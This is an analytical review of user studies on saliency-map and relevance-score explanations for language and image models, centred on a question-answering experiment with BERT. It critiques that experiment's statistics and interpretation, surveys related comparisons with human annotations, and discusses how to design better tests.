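For the main experiment, Pafla and colleagues divided 136 new participants into nine groups of 15 or 16. Everyone judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, without knowing how many were wrong. Five groups worked on one set of questions:

- The conservative LRP group saw the 15 top-scoring words of that map highlighted in the passage.
- The integrated gradients group saw the same kind of display for the other method.
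- The human-highlight group saw words that someone in the first part of the study had marked.
- The answer-only group saw only the answer itself highlighted in the passage.
- The no-map group saw a plain passage.

The other four groups judged a different set, with explanations written by people, explanations from ChatGPT, extracts from the passage, or nothing. ChatGPT received the passage, the question and the answer, and was told to explain why the answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

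The answer-only group is the most useful comparison for conservative LRP because its highlight shows where the answer is but not how the model found it. If relevance scores help people judge answers, participants who see them should do better than this group.

To keep participants' opinions of AI from affecting the comparison, the researchers told everyone that both the answers and the explanations came from an AI, even when people had produced them. They revealed the deception afterwards. In the human-highlight group, people had produced the answers as well as the highlights, and Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the wrong answers may have differed from BERT's. Those mistakes may therefore have been easier or harder to spot. The other four groups in the list all judged BERT's answers to the same eight questions, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between conservative LRP and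 no map.

After each question, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, the quality and helpfulness of the explanation on five-point scales, and their mental effort on a nine-point scale. The survey also recorded how long they took. Participants rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the AI once, after all eight questions. For the two groups without explanations, the study measured only accuracy and time.

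Two features of the set-up may have encouraged people to accept answers. The form asked anyone who rejected an answer to supply the correct one, so rejecting an answer took more work than accepting it. Participants also earned the £0.50 accuracy bonus only if they judged all eight answers correctly, and at the study's average accuracies they had roughly a 6% chance of doing so.

### Judgement accuracy

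| Group | Question set | Correct judgements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | maps | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |
| Integrated gradients | maps | 97 of 120 | 80.8% |
| Human highlights | maps | 92 of 128 | 71.9% |
| Answer only | maps | 86 of 120 | 71.7% |
| No map | maps | 95 of 120 | 79.2% |
| Human text | text | 92 of 120 | 76.7% |
| ChatGPT text | text | 81 of 120 | 67.5% |
| Extracts | text | 81 of 120 | 67.5% |
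| No explanation | text | 87 of 120 | 72.5% |

The five map-question groups did not differ significantly (p = .28). If the kind of map made no difference, differences at least this large would turn up in more than a quarter of such experiments. The four text-question groups didn't differ significantly either (p = .33). Pafla and colleagues had predicted that human highlights would do best, the two machine maps next and the answer-only display worst, but the accuracy figures did not support that order.

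Conservative LRP's gap to the no-map group is 72.5 − 79.2 = −6.7 percentage points. If all 240 judgements were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.725 × 0.275 / 120 + 0.792 × 0.208 / 120) ≈ 0.055

and the 95% range would run from about −17.5 to +4.1 points. In truth it is wider. Each person made eight judgements, and some people read more carefully than others, so eight judgements from one person carry less information than eight from different people. If two judgements by the same person had a correlation of only 0.1, the range would be about −21 to +7. Even that doesn't allow for the choice of questions. Everyone in these groups saw the same eight, and another eight might have given a different gap.

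The data are thus compatible with a modest benefit, no effect, or serious harm. Pafla and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to detect or rule out the effects typical in this field. They cite a meta-analysis in which adding explanations to AI assistance changed performance by only 0.07 standard deviations. Yet in their advice to designers, they write as if human explanations had led to worse performance than no explanations. Performance was 71.9% with human highlights and 79.2% with no explanations, but that difference is no more certain than the one for conservative LRP.

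Participants shown conservative LRP made one more correct judgement out of 120 than those shown the answer-only display. This comparison is just as imprecise, but it gives a designer no reason to prefer relevance scores to a simple marker on the answer. The integrated gradients group had the highest accuracy, eight percentage points above the conservative LRP group, but made only two more correct judgements than the group with no map.

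### Which maps people found helpful

Helpfulness ratings differed more clearly between conditions than accuracy did. Participants rated conservative LRP maps as less helpful than human highlights (p < .001) and the answer-only display (p < .01). They also rated integrated gradients below the answer-only display and 1.2 points below human highlights on the five-point scale.

These p-values are probably too small. The pairwise tests have around 230 degrees of freedom, which matches the number of ratings rather than the roughly 30 people who gave them, so the tests treat eight ratings by one person as eight independent observations. The broader analysis did allow for repeated ratings and also found that the kind of map affected helpfulness (p < .01). It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that people preferred the human and answer-only displays, but the exact strength of the evidence for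 each pair seems less certain.

Neither of the preferred displays contained any information about how BERT worked. The human highlights came from people explaining their own answers, and the answer-only display just marked the output. The higher ratings for these displays therefore can't reflect better insight into the model. Readers more likely preferred them because they showed which sentence to check, whereas with 15 scattered words readers had to search for it.

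Participants took longer with integrated gradients maps than with human highlights or the answer-only display. When the answer was right, they also rated the integrated gradients maps lower in quality than those two displays. Conservative LRP didn't differ significantly from any other display in time or quality, and none of the four displays differed significantly in satisfaction or trust.

### Right answers and wrong answers

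Whether the AI's answer was right affected participants far more than the kind of explanation did. Across all nine groups, they accepted 515 of the 544 right answers (94.7%) but rejected only 283 of the 544 wrong ones (52.0%). They also took longer over wrong answers, reported more effort and gave the accompanying explanations lower ratings. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with saliency maps, also reports that the AI's accuracy strongly influenced the results and that the features of the explanation had surprisingly little impact.

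Part of the drop from 94.7% to 52.0% may come from how the researchers chose the questions. For the human-highlight group, they needed wrong answers that people had given and highlighted, so the wrong-answer questions in the map set had already misled at least one person in the first part of the study. The right-answer questions came from a pool that people and BERT had both answered correctly. The wrong answers were therefore probably harder to judge for reasons unrelated to AI. Participants' confidence correlated weakly (0.15) with being correct, so they had a faint sense of when they were struggling.

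Anyone who wants to know whether conservative LRP causes over-reliance needs its accuracy on wrong answers alone. The article reports accuracy by kind of explanation and accuracy by answer correctness, but not the two together. A rough estimate is possible because participants made only 29 errors on right answers in the whole experiment. If these were spread evenly, each group made about three, and the rest of its errors were acceptances of wrong answers:

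| Group | All errors | Estimated share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative LRP | 33 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 23 | 33% |
| Human highlights | 36 | 51% |
| Answer only | 34 | 51% |
| No map | 25 | 36% |

By this estimate, over-reliance was about 13 percentage points higher with conservative LRP maps than with a plain passage. The same was true of the answer-only display, so the effect, if it is real, may come from highlighting near the answer rather than from anything specific to relevance scores. The estimate has a wide margin of error because each share is based on only about 15 people.

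People accepted wrong answers even when they saw no explanation. The no-map and no-explanation groups together made 58 errors. Even if all 29 errors on right answers came from those two groups, they must have accepted at least 29 of their 120 wrong answers.

### The dilemma of AI errors

Pafla and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of what they call the dilemma of AI errors. People value an explanation that makes a right answer convincing. But when the answer is wrong, a convincing explanation may lead them to accept it, while a poor one may make them suspicious. A method that produces more convincing explanations could therefore do more harm when the model errs. The Genghis Khan map may be an example, because seeing a word from the question highlighted beside the wrong answer might have reassured a reader.

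The paper's main evidence is that participants who trusted the AI more judged its answers less accurately. Accuracy had a correlation of −0.38 with trust, −0.26 with perceived helpfulness and −0.25 with satisfaction. With 106 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the trust correlation is about −0.53 to −0.20, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is an open question.

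One contributor is the error rate. Pafla and colleagues themselves say that the correlation partly reflects a test in which half the answers were wrong. The following invented readers show how much this can matter:

| Reader | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Accuracy if 50% are wrong | Accuracy if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 98% | 80% | 59% | 94% |
| Sceptical | 88% | 30% | 79% | 87% |

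Each reader behaves the same way in both of the last two columns. The sceptic is far more accurate when half the answers are wrong, but the trusting reader is far more accurate when one in twenty is wrong, so the correlation between trust and accuracy changes sign. The correlation of −0.38 therefore depends on how often the answers are wrong, and is not a general fact about trust in AI or about saliency maps.

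Participants rated their trust after judging all eight answers, so judging accurately may have lowered their trust, rather than low trust making them more accurate. Nobody told them which answers were wrong, but those who spotted three or four mistakes knew that the AI was unreliable and had more reason to give it a low rating than those who missed the mistakes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues gave 577 participants AI-made diagrams with error rates of 10%, 30% or 50%. Seeing more errors reduced people's use of the AI, which provides some support for this explanation, although use isn't the same as stated trust.

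The helpfulness correlation has the same weakness, because participants rated each explanation after judging the answer. Someone who had just rejected an answer would be unlikely to call the highlights supporting it helpful. People who caught more mistakes would therefore give lower average ratings, even if the highlights did not influence any of their decisions.

The correlations also pool all seven groups that saw an explanation, including the three with text, so they don't show how trust and accuracy were related for conservative LRP specifically. The groups that saw no explanation didn't rate their trust, so they can't serve as a comparison. If trust and accuracy had been just as negatively related in those groups, explanations couldn't be the cause.

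Participants found integrated gradients maps the least helpful and took longer over them, but were most accurate with them. Pafla and colleagues speculate that the unhelpful maps made people examine the answers more thoroughly. The longer times are consistent with this, but the no-map group was nearly as accurate (95 correct judgements against 97) without an unhelpful map to prompt closer examination. People also found conservative LRP maps less helpful than human highlights, but were about as accurate with them (72.5% with the LRP maps and 71.9% with the highlights). The explanation is weak because it fits only one of the two machine-generated maps and because the accuracies don't differ significantly.

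A direct test of the dilemma would pair both good and bad explanations with both right and wrong answers. In the 2024 question-answering experiment, the explanation always supported the answer shown, so the two varied together. The researchers recommend the fuller design for future work. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) came closer to it, with 85 doctors and medical students who each examined 80 chest X-rays. Explanations helped or harmed depending on how correct they were and whether that matched the correctness of the AI's advice. For example, explanations with a lot of incorrect content did harm when the advice was right. This makes the general idea behind the dilemma more credible, but the evidence comes from a different task with different explanations. The results of the question-answering experiment are compatible with the dilemma but don't demonstrate it.

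### Explanation confirmation bias

Pafla and colleagues' other interpretation is that viewers approve of a map if it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. They call this "explanation confirmation bias". They noticed it in themselves while preparing the study, when they were pleased by maps that marked the words they expected and frustrated by maps that didn't.

If viewers do this, their approval measures how plausible a map looks rather than how faithfully it reflects the model, and they would mark down a map like the one that highlighted the copyright tag on the horse photographs.

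Participants rated human highlights as higher in quality than integrated gradients maps only when the answer was right. The researchers take this to mean that people agree on which words matter for a right answer and give higher ratings to maps that mark them. They also cite earlier work by Katelyn Morrison and colleagues, whose participants said they found explanations reassuring when the explanations agreed with their own assessment, whether or not that assessment was correct.

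The same ratings could also reflect how useful the maps were for the task, which wouldn't be a bias. When an answer is right, a highlight on the relevant sentence lets the reader confirm it quickly, while a scattered map doesn't. When the answer is wrong, no highlight supporting it is much use. The answer-only display fits this explanation well, because participants also rated it above integrated gradients for right answers.

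The experiment can't separate the two accounts because these participants weren't asked which words they would have marked. A researcher could ask them before showing the map, then check whether ratings rise the more the map matches their choices, including when it supports a wrong answer. The evidence is also weaker for conservative LRP than for integrated gradients, because quality ratings didn't differ significantly between conservative LRP maps and human highlights.

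Even if people were proven to be biased when they rate maps, that wouldn't show that maps change their decisions about answers. In a later argument paper, *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson et al., 2026), the same three researchers and Jesse Hoey state more firmly that saliency maps can increase confirmation bias and that explanations of this kind can increase over-reliance. They cite several other studies for the claim about over-reliance. The 2024 experiment alone supports neither claim, because it didn't measure people's expectations and found no significant difference in accuracy.

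### Short passages and untrained readers

The short passages also limit what the study can show about when maps help. They had at most 175 words, which most people can read in about a minute, and someone who can read everything doesn't need help finding the relevant part. Pafla and colleagues suggest that maps might be more useful for orienting readers in longer texts. They advise designers to offer maps as a way to explore a text, not as explanations, and to encourage users to check answers thoroughly with or without a map. The suggestion about longer texts is reasonable, but the study didn't test it.

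The participants were also new to saliency maps and had no training in what an explanation should contain. Each saw only one kind of map, so someone who rated a conservative LRP map 3 out of 5 wasn't comparing it with the alternatives. Developers who work with relevance scores every day might find the maps more useful.

The experiment also averaged and trimmed the relevance scores to make the display readable. A poor result could therefore come from the scores or from this processing, and the experiment has no condition that would distinguish the two.

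Participants also couldn't ask the system questions. Pafla and colleagues think people would handle wrong answers better if they could ask why another answer, such as "Khagan" in the Genghis Khan question, wasn't right.

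## What other studies with people found about relevance maps

Few studies have compared conservative LRP with human judgement. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text classifiers, and *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2024) applied it to question answering. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) used both of the method's rules on one language model but only the LayerNorm rule on three others. All three studies compared maps with words that people had marked or looked at. The participants never saw a map, so the results can't show whether maps help anyone.

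In two other studies, people worked with explanations from methods other than conservative LRP. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed people LRP maps of an image network. Brandl, Hershcovich and Søgaard (2022), in *Evaluating Deep Taylor Decomposition for Reliability Assessment in the Wild*, gave journalists highlights from Deep Taylor Decomposition, the older theory of relevance rules. These results may not hold for conservative LRP on a Transformer.

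### Marking the same words as people

Eberle and colleagues used 263 film-review sentences from SST-2 in which paid annotators had marked the words that supported their verdict. They computed conservative LRP maps for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and kept as many top-scoring words in each sentence as the annotators had marked. (They also changed the rule for GELU, so that relevance passes through it in proportion to the activations.) They measured the match with Cohen's kappa:

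kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means identical choices, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose a person and a map each mark 5 words of a 20-word sentence and have 3 in common. They agree on those 3 words and on the 13 that neither marked, so the observed agreement is 16/20, or 0.8. The agreement expected by chance is 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.625)/(1 − 0.625), or about 0.47.

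The kappa for the film reviews was 0.46, almost the same as in this example. It was 0.41 for DynaSent, another set of sentences labelled by sentiment.

These figures look less modest when compared with the agreement between people. When Eberle and colleagues had people mark evidence in short biographies, the kappa between two sets of human markings ranged from 0.40 to 0.73, depending on the occupation described. Brandl and Eberle personally instructed three annotators to mark evidence for and against claims about climate change, and the average kappa between them was only 0.36. The tasks differ, so these numbers are not an exact ceiling, but a kappa of 0.46 may not be far below what a second person would reach.

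### When a map should disagree with people

The biographies were of nurses, surgeons, dentists, physicians and psychologists, and the models had to name the occupation. The annotators marked no gendered words as evidence, but the models' five top-scoring words included some, most often with LRP on GPT-2. In the data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men, so the models could use gender as a shortcut.

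If a model takes that shortcut, a faithful map has to highlight words like "she", which lowers its agreement with people. Eberle and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's reliance on gendered words may be one reason its maps matched the human markings less well than the other models' maps did. A developer looking for bias would want to see these maps, even though they score worst against human markings.

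A map can also agree with people without containing any information about a model. On film reviews, a fixed list of words such as "funny", "dull" and "compelling" would probably match human markings fairly well. Agreement therefore measures plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses the same words as people do, and it is not evidence of usefulness, because nobody has used the map for a task. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller evaluation would have to show people the markings again and ask whether these help them understand the model.

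### One label rather than another

The biographies were also used to test difference maps, which explain the score of one label minus the score of another. Philosophers and social scientists have argued that people naturally explain things by contrast, for example by explaining why someone is a nurse rather than a physician. If so, difference maps should look more like human explanations.

Eberle and colleagues asked some annotators to mark which words in a biography showed why the person was described as a nurse, and others to mark which showed why it was a nurse rather than a physician. Three people marked each of the 100 biographies for each question. Adding the contrast halved the average number of marked words from 8 to 4, but people largely chose from the same words. Difference maps agreed with human markings about as well as ordinary maps did. The two kinds of map were very similar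 for RoBERTa, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across model sizes, compared with 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which writes its label out as text.

This is weak evidence against difference maps, because they are meant to isolate what separates two labels, not to resemble human explanations. They may be worth computing when a model is less confident in choosing between its top two labels. For RoBERTa, the two kinds of map differed more in those cases, which are also when a user would most want to know why the model chose one label over the other.

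The choice between the two kinds of map hardly matters when there are only two labels. For the film reviews, the two kinds had a kappa of 0.99, because evidence for "positive" was already evidence against "negative".

### Finding the answer in a passage

The webcam study by Brandl and colleagues is the most similar to the 2024 question-answering experiment. They trained four multilingual BERT-family Transformers on XQuAD, a translated part of SQuAD, and computed conservative LRP maps in English, Spanish and German. They detached the same parts of attention and normalization as Ali and colleagues did.

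In this study, the "human rationale" was the correct answer, on average two or three words long. The researchers used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well a map's scores separate these words from the rest of the passage. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer word scores higher than a randomly chosen other word, so 50% is chance. Conservative LRP scored between 67% and 96%, depending on the model and language, while the attention-based methods mostly stayed below 65%.

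In a 97-word English passage, an AUC of 96% means that about four other words rank above a typical answer word, while an AUC of 67% means that about 31 do. The weakest maps therefore identified the answer only roughly, even though the researchers had removed the questions that a model answered badly.

A display can also score perfectly on this measure without helping people judge answers. One that highlights only the model's answer scores 100% whenever that answer is exactly right, although it shows nothing about how the model found it. In the 2024 experiment, people who saw such a display judged answers no more accurately than people who saw a plain passage.

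### Where people look

Some researchers use eye movements instead of marked words, because people can't easily say which words they relied on. In the webcam study, 126 English, 51 Spanish and 19 German readers searched for the answer to a question while software estimated which words they were looking at. Their reading times separated the answer from the other words with an average AUC of 59% to 73%, lower than most of the LRP results.

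This doesn't mean that the models found the answers better than people did, because readers have to look at many words to find the right ones, and each word adds to the reading time. Webcam tracking is also imprecise. In a control group of ten people, its accuracy averaged 54% for those without glasses and 20% for those with them. Even so, ranking five explanation methods by reading times gave a similar order to ranking them by correct answers for 9 of the 12 combinations of model and language. Gaze is therefore an inexpensive substitute for marked words in such rankings, but it can't be better evidence than marked words that a method is useful.

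An earlier study, *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?* (Brandl, Eberle and colleagues, 2022), drew on laboratory eye-tracking recordings of 12 people reading film reviews and sentences from Wikipedia. For the Transformers, it used attention flow, a method that traces attention weights through the layers. It applied LRP only to two shallow networks, one convolutional and one with a single self-attention stage, so it has no results for conservative LRP.

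The study does show that the scores most similar to human gaze can differ from those most useful to a classifier. The LRP scores of the shallow networks correlated with gaze clearly less than attention flow did. But in a version of the activation test on a trained BERT model, the LRP rankings raised the probability of the correct label fastest. The LRP scores were also far more concentrated. Those from the self-attention network were about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over 4 words of a sentence, compared with about 11 words for human gaze. A classifier may need only two or three words from a sentence that a person has to read to understand.

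Gaze and marked words don't agree very well with each other either. On the film reviews, Eberle and colleagues found a kappa of 0.31 between gaze and the words people marked, and 0.26 between gaze and conservative LRP. The LRP maps matched people's markings better (0.46) than other people's eye movements did.

How well a relevance map agrees with people also depends on which people are asked. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, collected markings from six groups balanced by age and ethnicity. The groups disagreed systematically, and 16 Transformer models aligned best with older and/or white annotators. A single agreement figure therefore doesn't show which people the map agrees with.

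### Larger language models and their formatting

Brandl and Eberle tested Mistral-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B, which are much larger than the models in the other comparisons. They applied the 2022 LayerNorm rule to all four. They used the 2022 attention rule only for Mistral, because it gave more faithful results there than splitting relevance evenly between attention weights and tokens. The other three models got the even split, so the Mistral results are the closest to conservative LRP.

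One task was to decide whether a news article contained evidence of forced labour, such as abuse of vulnerable workers. Each article was about 945 tokens long, and annotators had marked the relevant passages. The researchers looked at the top 5% of tokens by each source and counted how many were formatting:

| Model | Human markings | LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2.9% | 17.4% |
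| Qwen3 | 2.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemma3 | 1.8% | 6.2% |

The human figures vary by model because the researchers ranked the words people had marked by their effect on each model. Formatting makes up about 12% of the articles, so LRP on Mistral picked it far more often than its frequency would suggest. The marker at the start of the text often had one of the highest scores. Other high-scoring tokens came from dates, places and the names of news agencies, while people had marked phrases about poverty, children and working conditions.

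Such a map may be right about the model even though a reader would probably call it useless. Brandl and Eberle point out that models need the structural tokens for their internal processing. A news agency's name could also be a shortcut that the model actually uses. Only a removal test can settle whether the map is right. In Brandl and Eberle's test, masking the tokens that LRP ranked highest lowered the model's preference for the correct answer, usually by more than masking the tokens that Gradient × Input ranked highest.

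The same test also compared LRP with explanations in which the model itself lists the words that support its answer, but the comparison isn't fair to LRP. Masking the listed words caused the steepest initial drop in the model's preference for its answer. However, the researchers had ordered those words by trying out which ones lowered that preference most, whereas LRP's word order had to be fixed in advance. When they masked the listed words in random order, the steep drop disappeared.

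### A hundred models and one label

A relevance map explains one trained model, and a different training run can change the map. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) trained CamemBERT, a French BERT-type model, 100 times on the same 8,000 press articles, changing only the random seed. They had each version classify ten short excerpts as news or opinion, and 42 people did the same and highlighted their reasons. The maps came from the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues, not from conservative LRP.

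All 100 models agreed on the label for eight of the ten excerpts, but their maps varied. The researchers correlated each map with the average of all the others, and the typical correlation was 0.6 to 0.8 for news and 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion pieces. When they kept only the top word of each explanation, agreement fell for people and fell much more for the maps.

This is a concern for trimmed displays like the one in the 2024 experiment, which kept 15 words. In the French study, the correlation between maps levelled off only at about 20 words for opinion pieces and 60 for news, so a shorter list shows the reader the part of the map that depends most on chance differences in training. Conservative LRP may behave differently, since the Chefer method discards negative scores and mixes in attention gradients. The variation also isn't necessarily an error. If two models reach the same label through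 different words, faithful maps of them should differ.

People also marked a few long phrases and left most of the text blank, whereas the maps scattered small scores over many separate words. Bogaert and colleagues made the maps look more like human highlights by choosing the colour thresholds for each text so that every colour covered as many words as in the human version. After this adjustment, maps from different training runs agreed more on the top word but less across all the words. The adjustment added no information about the model, so using it in a product could make a map more convincing without giving anyone a better reason to believe it.

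### Predicting what an image network will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 participants who had a technical background. They trained VGG16, a convolutional image network without attention heads, to recognise 20 kinds of object. The model made many mistakes, as the researchers intended, so that participants would have something to learn about its limits.

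The LRP variant separates positive from negative contributions and gives the positive ones double weight. For the example neuron, with contributions of 6 and −1 and a relevance of 5, it assigns 10 and −5, while the basic rule assigns 6 and −1. Both rules conserve the total of 5, but the variant exaggerates the conflict between the two inputs.

Each participant saw 14 photographs. For half of them, participants predicted whether the network would detect a cat, and for the other half, whether it would detect a horse. Each photograph appeared next to 12 similar examples with the network's classification of each. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples, but never of the photograph they had to predict. As a separate factor, half saw the network's numerical scores. Participants earned £0.50 for each correct prediction.

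Participants who saw maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = .045). The gain of 5.6 percentage points is less than one more correct prediction per 14 photographs. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported spread, runs from just above zero to about 11 points. The gain is about 0.5 standard deviations, which many researchers would call a medium effect. The numerical scores made no significant difference, and neither maps nor scores changed participants' confidence.

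Despite the gain, participants with maps still scored low. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, six times correctly and four times wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%, ten points more than they did. Participants didn't know this proportion, but the network had reported the animal in 9 of every 12 examples they saw, so they would have done better to count those reports and always answer "yes" than to rely on their own analysis.

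The article gives two sets of figures for the photographs that the network got wrong. The results section reports 46.9% correct predictions when the network saw an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. The conclusion has 49.2% and 43.8%. The second pair fits the overall score of the participants with maps almost exactly, so it probably describes that group alone. On this assumption, the rest follows by arithmetic:

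| What the network did | Photographs | Correct without maps | Correct with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Saw an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 45% | 49% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 30% | 44% |

Most of the benefit would then come from photographs in which the network missed the animal. This is the most encouraging reading of the study, because people want maps to help them anticipate failures. But it depends on four photographs, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't support conclusions about separate kinds of outcome. Even with maps, participants were wrong about these cases more often than right.

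The maps had a much larger effect on what participants talked about. When asked which features the network was sensitive to, participants mostly named things that a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or the outline of the animal. These made up 83.9% of the features named by participants with maps and 54.6% for those without maps, who mentioned the background and colours more often.

Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that maps help people notice features the network uses. Their figures support a weaker claim, that maps direct attention to whatever maps can show. The study didn't check separately which features the network depended on. Blur or poor lighting may well explain why a network misses a cat, and highlighting a region can't show either. The researchers raise this danger themselves.

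Noticing a feature is also not enough to predict the network's output. Someone may learn from the maps that the network responds to horses' legs but still not know how far the score would fall if a fence hid two of them.

### Help with judging texts

The journalist study is the only one in which professionals did a task from their own work. Brandl and colleagues asked journalists to judge the reliability of news texts, with or without help from RoBERTa-Large and highlights from Deep Taylor Decomposition. With this help, the journalists decided faster and better and became more critical of news sources.

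The result is favourable but ambiguous, because the journalists had both a classifier and highlights of its evidence. They could have improved just by following the classifier, and the highlights might have added nothing. Separating the two effects would require giving some journalists the classifier without the highlights.

Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot deceptive reviews with the help of a simpler model. Showing people only highlighted words improved their performance slightly, and showing them the model's prediction improved it much more. Highlights also raised people's trust in the model's predictions, even when the experimenters had chosen the words at random.

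*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of text explanations by number of participants. In it, 800 crowd workers evaluated seven saliency methods on two datasets. The abstract doesn't name the methods, so it doesn't support any claim about LRP. It does report notable differences in how saliency methods perform on language and on images, which is a reason not to apply Alqaraawi and colleagues' results for images of cats and horses to text.

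### Finding a flaw in the model

Maps are better suited to checking whether a model works for the right reasons. The best-known human experiment on this used LIME, a method that estimates importance by altering the input and observing how the output changes. As Alqaraawi and colleagues recount, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted it less after seeing the explanations. In another experiment, participants improved a text classifier by removing words that looked like poor evidence.

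Both results suggest that explanations help people judge a model, but the tests were easy. Snow is a large and obvious clue, and the experimenters had planted it. The text experiment had no group without explanations, so people might have been able to find the bad words just by reading a list.

The gendered words in the occupation study are a more realistic flaw because nobody planted them. The researchers found them by counting the top-scoring words across the test set. A single biography with "she" highlighted would have proved little. This suggests that developers may learn more by adding up relevance scores over many inputs than by looking at maps one at a time, though no experiment has compared the two with conservative LRP.

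### Which tasks benefit

The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* offers a way to order these results. It found the benefits of saliency maps mainly in tasks about the AI itself, such as predicting, evaluating or improving a model. The decisive condition was whether the task required people to know where the AI was attending. The studies with a control group or a human standard sort as follows:

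| Task | Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match people's marked words | Eberle and colleagues | conservative LRP | kappa 0.46 and 0.41 |
| Match the correct answer | Brandl and colleagues | conservative LRP | AUC 67% to 96% |
| Predict the model's output | Alqaraawi and colleagues | LRP for image networks | 60.7% correct, 55.1% without maps |
| Judge a text | Brandl and colleagues | Deep Taylor Decomposition | faster and better, with the classifier's help included |

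Participants in the 2024 experiment judged whether an answer was right. That depends on the passage, and the model's attention matters only if it helps them find the evidence.

According to the review, maps can help people answer questions about the world when the decisive features are visually distinct but hard to find unaided, such as a small abnormality in a large image. Correct highlighting of the relevant areas consistently improved people's performance. Highlighting is correct here if it falls on the part of the image that matters for the task. A faithful map does this only if the model used the right evidence. When the model has gone wrong, a faithful map may direct the reader to the wrong place.

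## Designing a human test that could detect a benefit

The claim that saliency maps help people is too vague to test, because each kind of help needs its own task. A map might help a reader catch a wrong answer, or it might help a developer predict the model's next output, find a flaw in the model, or locate the right paragraph in a long text.

| Claim: maps help people... | Task | What to measure |
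|---|---|---|
| judge answers | accept or reject the model's answer | right answers accepted, wrong answers rejected |
| understand the model | predict its output for a new input | correct predictions, against always naming the commonest output |
| find flaws | say whether a model has a planted flaw | flawed models caught, sound models cleared |
| search | find the evidence in a long text | time taken, correct passages found |

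The flaw task has to include sound models, because otherwise someone who calls every model flawed would get a perfect score. The task is also hard. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. In the search task, the obvious comparison for a relevance map is a display that highlights the question's own words wherever they occur in the text. If people do as well with that display, the gradients are unnecessary for this task.

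According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the task alone. A saliency map is therefore most likely to help people judge answers when the text is long enough that reading it all is slow, but checking a marked sentence is quick. Even then, the map may not help. As Pafla and colleagues summarise it, *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations based on feature importance typically don't let people verify a recommendation.

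### Ratings are not accuracy

Neither results from a different task nor people's opinions of an explanation can substitute for measuring their accuracy on the task of interest. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed this using photographs of meals. A simulated AI predicted whether fat made up more than a given share of a meal's nutrients, and was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

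In the first experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 65 people saw the AI's advice and both kinds of explanation, and made the decision themselves.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when predicting the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust when deciding (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

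The preference reversed between the two tasks. In the second, 68% of participants found the AI with the ingredient list more helpful, yet they caught fewer of its errors. A designer who went by the ratings would have picked the worse display for catching mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. These explanations weren't saliency maps, and an experiment about meals can't show that ratings always mislead, but it is enough to rule them out as a substitute for accuracy. (They are still worth collecting, since people may switch off a map they dislike.)

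Asking people to think aloud can also change the results. When 11 people talked through their reasoning during the second task, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, so interviews should be done in a separate study.

### Controls

People may judge answers differently with a map than with a plain passage for several reasons. The map may contain useful information about the model, or it may just show where the answer is. Any highlighting may also slow people down or make the answer look well supported. Each control rules out some of these explanations.

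| Compare the map with | What a difference shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| no map | the display as a whole changes decisions | which part of it does so |
| the answer alone marked | the extra marks change decisions | whether any other words would do as well |
| a shuffled map with equally many marked words | it matters which words have marks | whether the map beats plain text |
| human highlights | the map differs in effect from marks that people choose | whether insight into the model plays any part |

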